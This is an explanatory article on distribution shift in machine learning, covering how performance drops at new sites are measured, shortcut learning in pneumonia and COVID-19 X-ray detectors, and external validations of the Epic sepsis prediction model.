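# When models fail at new sites: distribution shift in medicine, remote sensing and ecology

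## How a drop in performance at a new site is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. It is one of the main reasons why a model with excellent test results can do badly somewhere else. Developers of a medical model typically have images from a handful of hospitals and want the model to work in many more. Similarly, ecologists and map-makers have data from a limited set of cameras or survey regions and want their models to work beyond them.

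A domain is one source of data with its own characteristics, such as a hospital, a scanner, a camera, a country or a year. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, includes examples from medicine, remote sensing and ecology. The hospital dataset contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The model learns to spot tumour in patches from some of the hospitals and is tested on patches from another. In the satellite dataset, the model identifies how a building or piece of land is used. Each domain is a region in a given year, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. The wildlife photos come from 323 camera traps (heat- or motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the field), each with its own angle, light, vegetation and mix of animals.

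The drop in performance is the difference between a model's score on new examples from the training domains (in-distribution) and its score on domains absent from training (out-of-distribution). This difference alone can be misleading, because the choice of metric can hide a failure and the new site may simply be harder.

### What can differ between two sites

A new site can change how the inputs look, how common each class is, or what the label means. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) name these changes in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. In acquisition shift, a different scanner or imaging protocol produces a different picture of the same anatomy. In prevalence shift, the share of sick patients changes, but sick patients look the same as before. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, where X is the image and Y is the label. In annotation shift, two sites would label the same image differently,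 perhaps because they use different grading scales. Castro and colleagues have two further categories, for changes in the patient population and in how a disease shows itself in the body.

Real sites tend to combine these shifts. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution scans from a 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in a clinic on ordinary 1.5-tesla scans. Image quality changes, and so do the size and appearance of the prostate. Prevalence can also differ widely. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD.

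The right repair depends on what has changed. If only prevalence has changed, a light correction of the model's outputs is often enough. A new scanner usually calls for harmonising the images or further training, and a change in the meaning of the labels may require relabelling the data. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn that a prevalence correction can do serious harm when the scanner is the real cause. In their samples of 250 mammography exams, a check that compared only the model's outputs caught 25% of the changes in scanner mix, while checks that compared the images through a pretrained network caught at least 80%.

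### Rankings, thresholds and probabilities

Most of these models output a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and it is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for a perfect ordering.

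AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it cannot be used to detect a threshold that no longer fits. Suppose that at the first hospital every sick patient scores between 0.55 and 0.90 and every healthy one between 0.10 and 0.45. The developers set the threshold at 0.50, and the model makes no mistakes. At a second hospital, a different scanner halves every score. Sick patients still score above healthy ones, so AUROC is still 1.0, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the model misses every sick patient and its sensitivity is zero.

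Real cases are less extreme, but the same problem occurs. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that two sets of outputs with the same ordering have the same AUROC even if their values are far apart, so the best threshold for one group of patients can be quite wrong for another. This has happened with breast-screening AI on different mammography machines.

When a model still ranks cases correctly at a new site, adjusting its decision threshold can repair the drop in performance. This requires only a small labelled sample from the site and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it cannot correct a faulty ranking. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) used 10% of the images in each new dataset, between 48 and 102 images, to choose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. It then compared the old and new thresholds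 on the other 90%.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, can also fail on its own. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the condition. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* concerns a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 0.708 in the development cohort and 0.718 in an outside cohort of 100 patients, where the condition was rarer. The model overestimated risk in the outside cohort, with a calibration error of −1.043 on the log-odds scale, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of roughly 26%. With so few patients, the AUROC estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.576 to 0.831), so the evidence that calibration was lost is stronger than the evidence that ranking was preserved.

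When there are many classes, as in species recognition, researchers must also choose how to combine performance across them. The F1 score for one class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct detections, FP false ones and FN missed ones. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. If a model labels every photo "deer" in a set of 950 deer photos and 50 leopard photos, its accuracy is 95%, but its F1 is 0.97 for deer and 0 for leopards, which gives a macro F1 of 0.49. Koh and colleagues use macro F1 for their camera-trap data because rare and endangered animals are the ones that ecologists most need to count properly.

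### What prevalence does to alarms

Even a detector whose sensitivity and specificity hold perfectly steady can become useless at a new site, if the condition is rarer there. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients. At 10% prevalence, 100 patients are sick and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are true. At 1% prevalence, it flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Now 9 alarms in 108 are true, about 8%. In general, with prevalence π,

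share of true alarms = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which 11 teams built detectors of early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, an altered lining of the gullet that doctors inspect regularly by endoscope. The best system had an AUROC of 0.920 on 26,408 test images, about 12% of which showed such change. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, 32% of its alarms were true. When Jaspers and colleagues resampled the test set to hold one positive image for every hundred normal ones, which is closer to routine surveillance, the share of true alarms fell to 3.5%. A specificity of about 73% accounts for both figures, so the share fell because positive images were rarer, not because the detector got worse.

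Prevalence also affects some of the summary scores that people use to compare sites. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained classifiers for 30 medical image tasks and tested them first on balanced classes and then on sets where one class was up to ten times as common as another. Although nothing else changed between the tests, accuracy shifted by as much as 0.18 and F1 by as much as 0.46, while AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, stayed steady. A fall in F1 from one hospital to the next may therefore reflect only a different mix of patients. But because AUROC does not depend on prevalence, it also does not show the many false alarms that low prevalence brings.

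Godau and colleagues repaired much of this without any labelled images from the new site. They refitted the model's output probabilities using an estimate of the disease's prevalence there, and the error rate fell by a quarter on average. The method assumes that the disease looks the same at both sites. Their experiment ensured this, but it may not hold between real hospitals. Still, recalibration seems neglected, as they found only one study that mentioned it among 53 published studies that used the same datasets.

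### What to compare the new score with

Researchers usually measure a drop in performance with what Koh and colleagues call a train-to-train comparison. They train a model on the original sites, test it on held-out data from those sites, and compare the result with its score at the new sites. This is convenient because it requires only one model. However, the two tests use different images, and those from the new sites may be harder for any model, even one trained there.

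One of the WILDS datasets tests whether a model can draw a box around every wheat head, the spike that holds the grain, in overhead photographs of fields. The training images come from 18 photography sessions in five European countries, and the test images come from 21 sessions in Australia and North America. Accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, missed heads and false boxes, averaged over sessions. A model trained on the European images scored 77.1% on held-out images from the same sessions and 51.2% on the overseas images, a gap of 26 points. Some of that gap may come from harder images, because some regions grow wheat more densely than others and tightly packed heads are hard to tell apart whatever the training data.

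A test-to-test comparison would remove this doubt. Researchers would train a second model on data from the new sites and test both models on the same new-site images, so that only the training data differed. A fair comparison requires as much training data for the second model as for the first, and Koh and colleagues did not have enough new-site data for any of their ten datasets. Where they could, they used a compromise called mixed-to-test, in which they replaced part of the original training set with images from the new sites, kept the total size the same, and tested on the remaining new-site images.

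For wheat, half of each overseas session went into training and the other half was used for testing. On the same test images, the model with mixed training scored 63.3% and the model trained only on European images scored 49.6%. The shift itself therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, roughly half the drop found in the train-to-train comparison. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because a model that has to fit both European and overseas fields can do less well overseas than one trained only on overseas fields.

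Individual sessions differ a great deal, as four of the results from Koh and colleagues show:

| Photography session | European training | Mixed training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas, May 2016 | 53.2% | 73.5% | 20.3 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, April 2020 | 17.9% | 48.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, March 2020 | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |

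A model trained on images of the Kansas fields has no special difficulty with them, so the European model's low score there is mostly due to distribution shift. The photos taken at Maricopa in March are harder. They have strong contrast and many heads are hidden under leaves, and even a model whose training included images from that session gets barely a third right. The European model's score barely drops at Saskatoon.

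Train-to-train is good enough when the sites are interchangeable. Koh and colleagues use it for camera traps because they randomly assigned a large number of cameras to training and test and had no reason to expect one group to be harder. The random assignment has to be by camera, not by photo, because a fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly and models rely on it. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites earlier work by Beery, Van Horn and Perona in which results on held-out photos from cameras seen in training greatly overstated accuracy at new ones.

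Models in clinical statistics are often small enough to refit on a few hundred patients, so something close to a test-to-test comparison is practical. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) built a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, motor response and pupil reaction. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the training data. They then applied the model to 14 other groups of patients and refitted it in each group to find the best performance the same three predictors could achieve there.

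In a trial called SLIN the AUROC dropped to 0.68, and the refitted model also got 0.68. Nothing was wrong with the original model. The SLIN patients were more alike, and similar patients are harder to rank. In the HIT II trial the original model scored 0.69 and the refitted one 0.73, so there the model itself was partly to blame. The HIT I trial is the most awkward case for anyone who only watches for drops. The original model scored 0.72, a touch better than at home, yet refitting raised that to 0.79. An easier group of patients had covered up a model that fitted them poorly. (The refitted figures are upper bounds, since Nieboer and colleagues computed them on the same patients they used for refitting.)

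These comparisons give the size of the loss but not its source. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the loss into parts. Their running example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It scores 70% in West Virginia, where it was developed, and 61% in Maryland. Write P for the old site, Q for the new one and S for the kinds of input that are common at both. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average error on inputs like x at the old and the new site, and E with a subscript means the average over that population. Then the rise in error is

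E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is large when Maryland has more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and giving such people more weight in training may help. The second term compares people of the same kind in both states to show whether the link between their characteristics and having a job has changed. If it has, more West Virginian data will not help, and the developers need new labels from Maryland or better input variables. The third term covers people who were rare or absent in the training data, and the remedy is to survey them. To estimate the three terms, Cai and colleagues need enough labelled data from the new site to evaluate a model there, though less than they would need to train one.

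## Pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors on chest X-rays from other hospitals

Radiology networks were already matching specialists on some chest X-ray tasks before anyone had checked whether they worked at a second hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first such check. They used 158,323 radiographs: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one type of image-recognition network, DenseNet-121, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept the Indiana images for testing. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

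| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model lost 5.5 points at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model lost 8.5 at NIH. In a rough comparison using the table's figures, the NIH model scored 10.7 points below the Mount Sinai model on the Mount Sinai images, while the Mount Sinai model scored only 3.3 points below the NIH model on the NIH images. The drops at Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the significance test could easily have missed a real drop.

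The model trained on both hospitals seems far better than the others on pooled images, with an AUROC of 0.931, but within each hospital it was only about as good as the model trained there alone. The difference in pneumonia prevalence, which was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, explains this discrepancy. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled images.

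### How the hospital becomes a clue

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 90 of the patients at A have pneumonia but only 10 at B. A model that recognises the hospital and nothing else gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Now pick one sick and one healthy patient at random:

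- The sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B in 47% of pairs (90/100 × 990/1,900). The model ranks these correctly.
- The reverse happens in 5% of pairs, and the model ranks these wrongly.
- In the other 48%, both patients come from the same hospital and their scores tie, which AUROC counts as half a success.

The AUROC is 0.47 + 0.24 = 0.71, from a model that has learned nothing about lungs. Within either hospital it would be 0.5.

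Even a network that examines the lungs gains from recognising the hospital. The odds of pneumonia are 90 to 910 at A and 10 to 990 at B, nearly a tenfold difference. Knowing the hospital is therefore about as informative as seeing a shadow ten times as common in sick lungs as in healthy ones. Standard training minimises the average error over all training images, so it rewards the use of both clues alike. At a third hospital, the visual traits that separated A from B may still vary from image to image, but they are no longer related to pneumonia and only make the network's ranking of images less accurate.

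Zech and colleagues tested this directly with five training sets of 20,000 patients each. Every set had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
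| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Models trained on more lopsided splits did better on pooled images, but all of them did worse at Indiana than the model trained on the balanced set. The size of that loss is uncertain because the Indiana figures are imprecise (0.552 to 0.730 for the first row, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set), but the gain on pooled images is clear.

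The shortcut requires a network to recognise the hospital, which is very easy. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have fixed this, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

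Training at a single hospital does not rule out the shortcut either. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Differences in labeling probably also account for some of the drop between hospitals. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. This is an annotation shift, which changing the images would not remove.

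### COVID-19 models and the worst case

In the first year of the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their X-rays of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another, so the source of an image predicted its label perfectly. Rebalancing the data cannot help, because each source contains only one class.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They built a dataset the way published papers had, trained several networks on it, and tested them on held-out images and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. The Allen School, their department at the University of Washington, reported (2021) that performance stayed high on the held-out images but accuracy fell by half on the second dataset. They also trained models on the second dataset,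 which seemed less prone to the problem because it came from a single region, but those models showed a similar drop when tested elsewhere.

The team could not identify the shortcut from the drop alone, so they looked for it in three ways. They made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence the output. They also used generative networks to transform images and see which changes affected the classifier's output, and they edited images by hand. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Physics World reports in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* that others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School also lists left-right markers and the patient's diaphragm.

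More careful data collection removes at least some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one shortcut. In tests with these networks, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

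### A drop within one institution

Performance can also fall without any change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 model from the University of Chicago. It had an AUROC of 0.76 on 1,972 test patients from the original collection, which ran from early 2020 to February 2021. On 5,893 other patients from the same institution, its AUROC was 0.67. This second collection ran from March 2020 to January 2022, so the two periods overlap and the comparison is not simply between earlier and later patients. The team had already examined age, sex, vaccination, disease severity, equipment and imaging date, and none explained the difference.

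The obvious fixes did not work either. Further training on part of the second collection gave 0.70 on the rest of it, not a significant improvement. Redoing the last stage of training on the second collection alone gave 0.61, perhaps because that collection contained fewer patients.

Shenouda and colleagues then resampled the original training and validation patients 200 times, retrained the model each time, and tested every version on the same two test sets. The average score was 0.71 on the original test patients and 0.66 on the second collection, a gap of 5 points instead of the original 9. None of the 200 versions reached the original 0.76 (the best got 0.73), so much of the apparent drop came from a lucky first result. The remaining 5 points were statistically significant and are still unexplained. A team that trained only once could have reported a much larger or smaller gap, since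 the version with the best score on the original test patients lost 8 points on the second collection and the one with the worst score lost 2.

X-ray equipment did not explain the Chicago drop, but changing equipment can reduce performance more than changing hospitals. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on 300 images from one model of Fujifilm X-ray machine at one Spanish hospital. AUROC fell 9.8 points from its original score on images from the same Fujifilm model at a second hospital, and 18.9 points on images from that hospital's Carestream device, which processes images differently. It fell 33.5 points, to chance level, on images from a General Electric device, whose detector converts X-ray exposure into pixel values by a different rule. Each test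 set had only 94 images, so the order of these losses is more reliable than their exact sizes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent results differ sharply, even for the same pair of hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network types on each of four public datasets and tested them on the other three. The score of a DenseNet-161 trained on NIH images fell from 0.921 to 0.516 on images from Stanford Hospital, barely better than guessing. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also tested a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images on Stanford images, and its average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. At two hospitals in Hanoi, its average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the findings that could be compared.

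The hospitals themselves cannot account for such a difference, which comes partly from the labels. Chapagai and colleagues tested on labels that several radiologists had agreed on, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had mostly extracted from reports. Some of the near-chance scores also seem to come from unstable training. Rafferty and Rajan trained two closely related networks on Boston images and tested them on Spanish ones, and one scored 0.860 while the other scored 0.485. They ran each network only once, which the Chicago results show is risky.

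Despite the milder result, the DenseNet of Chapagai and colleagues missed nearly all cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford when its decision thresholds were set on NIH data. Its sensitivity was 0.424 at NIH and 0.008 at Stanford, where it caught one case in 121. It still ranked oedema cases well, with an AUROC above 0.82. Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps, which had helped to expose the COVID-19 shortcuts, could warn of errors in individual decisions. Combining the model's confidence with a measure of how well the map focused on the chest predicted errors barely better than confidence alone, and on the Hanoi images it made the DenseNet's warnings worse.

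A commercial system from Thailand shows a smaller version of the same pattern. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, developed it on 874,858 radiographs from one Bangkok hospital and tested it at 13 hospitals across the country. Average AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.970, and sensitivity fell from 92.4% to 82.2%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, sensitivity fell from 91% to 67%. Chamveha and colleagues, half of whom work for the developer, attribute the lower sensitivity to the threshold. This explanation fits atelectasis, where AUROC hardly changed, but not lung nodules, where AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.936.

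There is much less evidence for foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Their pretraining data may already include images from the supposedly new hospital. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, notes that the developers of one such model, CheXficient, had used the Hanoi dataset, so its score there is not an external validation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same is true of the other foundation models in the audit. An ordinary network in the same audit was nearly perfect on held-out images from its own source and much worse on two outside collections.

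The evidence does not yet show that the gap has narrowed. The best recent AUROCs fall less at new hospitals than those of 2018, but Chapagai and colleagues used much the same network and training data as Zech and colleagues, so their smaller loss probably reflects different findings, labels and test hospitals more than better models. Thresholds set at one hospital still work poorly at others. High scores on small outside samples are weak evidence of progress. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every method did better on the external images than on the internal ones, but the external set had only 79 images and a different mix of conditions.

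### Whether more hospitals are enough

Some evidence supports the common suggestion that developers train on more hospitals. In the 2018 study, the model trained on two hospitals had the highest score at Indiana, 0.815, though with a wide margin of error. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a gain of about 0.095 in AUROC at a held-out site after pretraining on unlabelled images from two others. An advantage of pretraining without labels is that the network cannot learn at that stage that one hospital has more pneumonia. However, one of the three sites, the RSNA collection, consists of relabelled NIH images, so not every held-out site was really new.

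Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence against the reply in *When More is Less*. They trained models for nine labels on one of four datasets, then added a second dataset and tested on both hospitals. They divided patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and scored each model on the group where it performed worst. In 47 of 108 settings (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered this score, even though the test included that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital shortcut would label correctly and fell for the rest. The losses tended to be larger when the disease was rarer at the added hospital.

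Some of those losses may occur because accuracy depends on a threshold, and a model that sees many more healthy patients in training will call fewer people sick, whether or not it has learned a shortcut. Compton and colleagues trained on at most two hospitals and did not test at a third, so their result does not rule out that training on twenty would work.

They tried to fix this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until prevalence matched. This improved 45 of the 47 bad cases, but the two-hospital model then beat the single-hospital model in only 33. Balancing did harm in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had already been helping, probably because it discarded data. Matching prevalence also doesn't remove the visual differences between hospitals' images. A network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from an 8-by-8-pixel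 patch at the centre of the image. Adding hospitals is still worth trying, but developers need to check disease rates by hospital and scanner before pooling the images, and to keep at least one hospital out of training.

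## The Epic sepsis alert outside its developer's data

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, so hospitals use software to estimate each patient's risk. One of the most common programs is the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, whose electronic record software more than half of US hospitals and health systems had in 2021. Most of the X-ray networks in the previous section were research models, but the Epic model was already alerting staff at hundreds of hospitals when independent evidence on its accuracy was still scarce.

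The original version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the sum into a risk, and a penalty during training keeps the weights small. The inputs come from the patient's electronic record and include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. The model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and Epic suggests an alert threshold between 5 and 8. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

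### The Michigan validation

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic sepsis model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic and its partner health systems had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

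Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709 (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total), and 12% of those involved sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, compared with the model's 33%.

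Many of the 843 true alerts also concerned patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of the patients whose antibiotics were not timely, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

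### Which scores count, and what counts as sepsis

Distribution shift may not explain all of the 13 to 20 point loss at the new hospital, because the Michigan researchers also measured performance differently from Epic. Epic's developers counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

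The choice of scores has a very large effect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan's academic medical centre and gave each one the highest score that the original model had produced up to a certain point. The patients and the definition of sepsis stayed the same, and only that point changed:

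| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row is better than Epic's own figures, even though it comes from the hospital where the model supposedly failed. But it is useless as a measure of forecasting, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. Septic patients' longer stays probably inflate it further. They stayed for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so their scores had more time to reach a high peak.

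An example shows the subtler difference between the second and third rows. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Because antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, the order pushes the score over the threshold at 12:20. The patient meets the formal criteria at 12:55. A standard evaluation credits the model with a warning 35 minutes ahead, although the doctor had acted before the warning. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, clinicians had ordered a treatment or a test such as a blood culture before the patient met the criteria.

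Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, which suggests that its reliance on clinicians' suspicions accounts for part of the loss but not all of it.

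The definition of sepsis also affects the model's measured performance, though less dramatically. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's revised model silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in the north-eastern United States. Its AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's quality reporting definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the most common definition in research) and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The share of encounters classified as sepsis also varied by definition, from 1.2% to 2.9%.

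That nine-point range comes from the revised model, so we can't use it to determine exactly how much the definition of sepsis contributed to the original gap at Michigan. But Dutta and colleagues also cite an outside evaluation of the original model by Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, much as Epic had. The model's AUROC in that evaluation was 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

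### How much depends on the patients

Nobody has isolated how much of the Michigan gap comes from differences between its patients and those at Epic's three health systems, the only part that would count as a shift in the patients themselves. But two later studies show that the model's performance depends on the hospital. The larger study compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A plausible reason is that very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood results whether or not they have sepsis. With nine hospitals, however, it is hard to separate the effects of three factors that tend to occur together.

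*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the original model at four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition and excluding every score from after the onset of sepsis. Although the method was the same at each system, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at one to 0.84 at another. This is better evidence of a real difference between sites than the Michigan result, because the method of measurement cannot explain it.

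The model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 encounters from 2023. The original model raised an alert in 2,253 of the 5,433 encounters with sepsis, but half of those alerts came after onset, so only about one case in five had an alert in time. The hospital's setup may explain part of the delay, since the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. Ostermayer and colleagues think the results were poor partly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic and Black, differ from those in Epic's training data, but they do not compare the model's accuracy between groups.

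A 2026 systematic review covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC in the review was 0.65, below the range that Epic reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Because the studies differ in their patients and methods, this average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. Epic points out that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

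### Epic's defence

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded to the Michigan validation by saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical" setup and had skipped the tuning that every hospital needs. The company said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while doctors and nurses on the ward would want a higher one.

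The choice of threshold cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan had adopted it for its own alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases. Tuning could not have improved the model's ranking of patients either, because the original model used the same fixed weights at every site.

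Epic had better support for its claim that the model could have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients' antibiotics were late, and the model raised about 38 alerts in total for every one of these patients. A team dedicated to checking alerts might accept that ratio, but a busy ward nurse probably would not. Epic also stresses in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that the benefit depends on the clinical routines around a model, and says that it gives every health system a tool for measuring the model's accuracy on its own patients.

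Proof that patients did better would be the best answer to poor accuracy figures. After the study by Kamran and colleagues, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The 44% comes from a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, which Dutta and colleagues consider highly prone to bias. The Cull study identified septic patients by billing codes, and an alert that makes staff more aware of sepsis can lead them to record milder cases.

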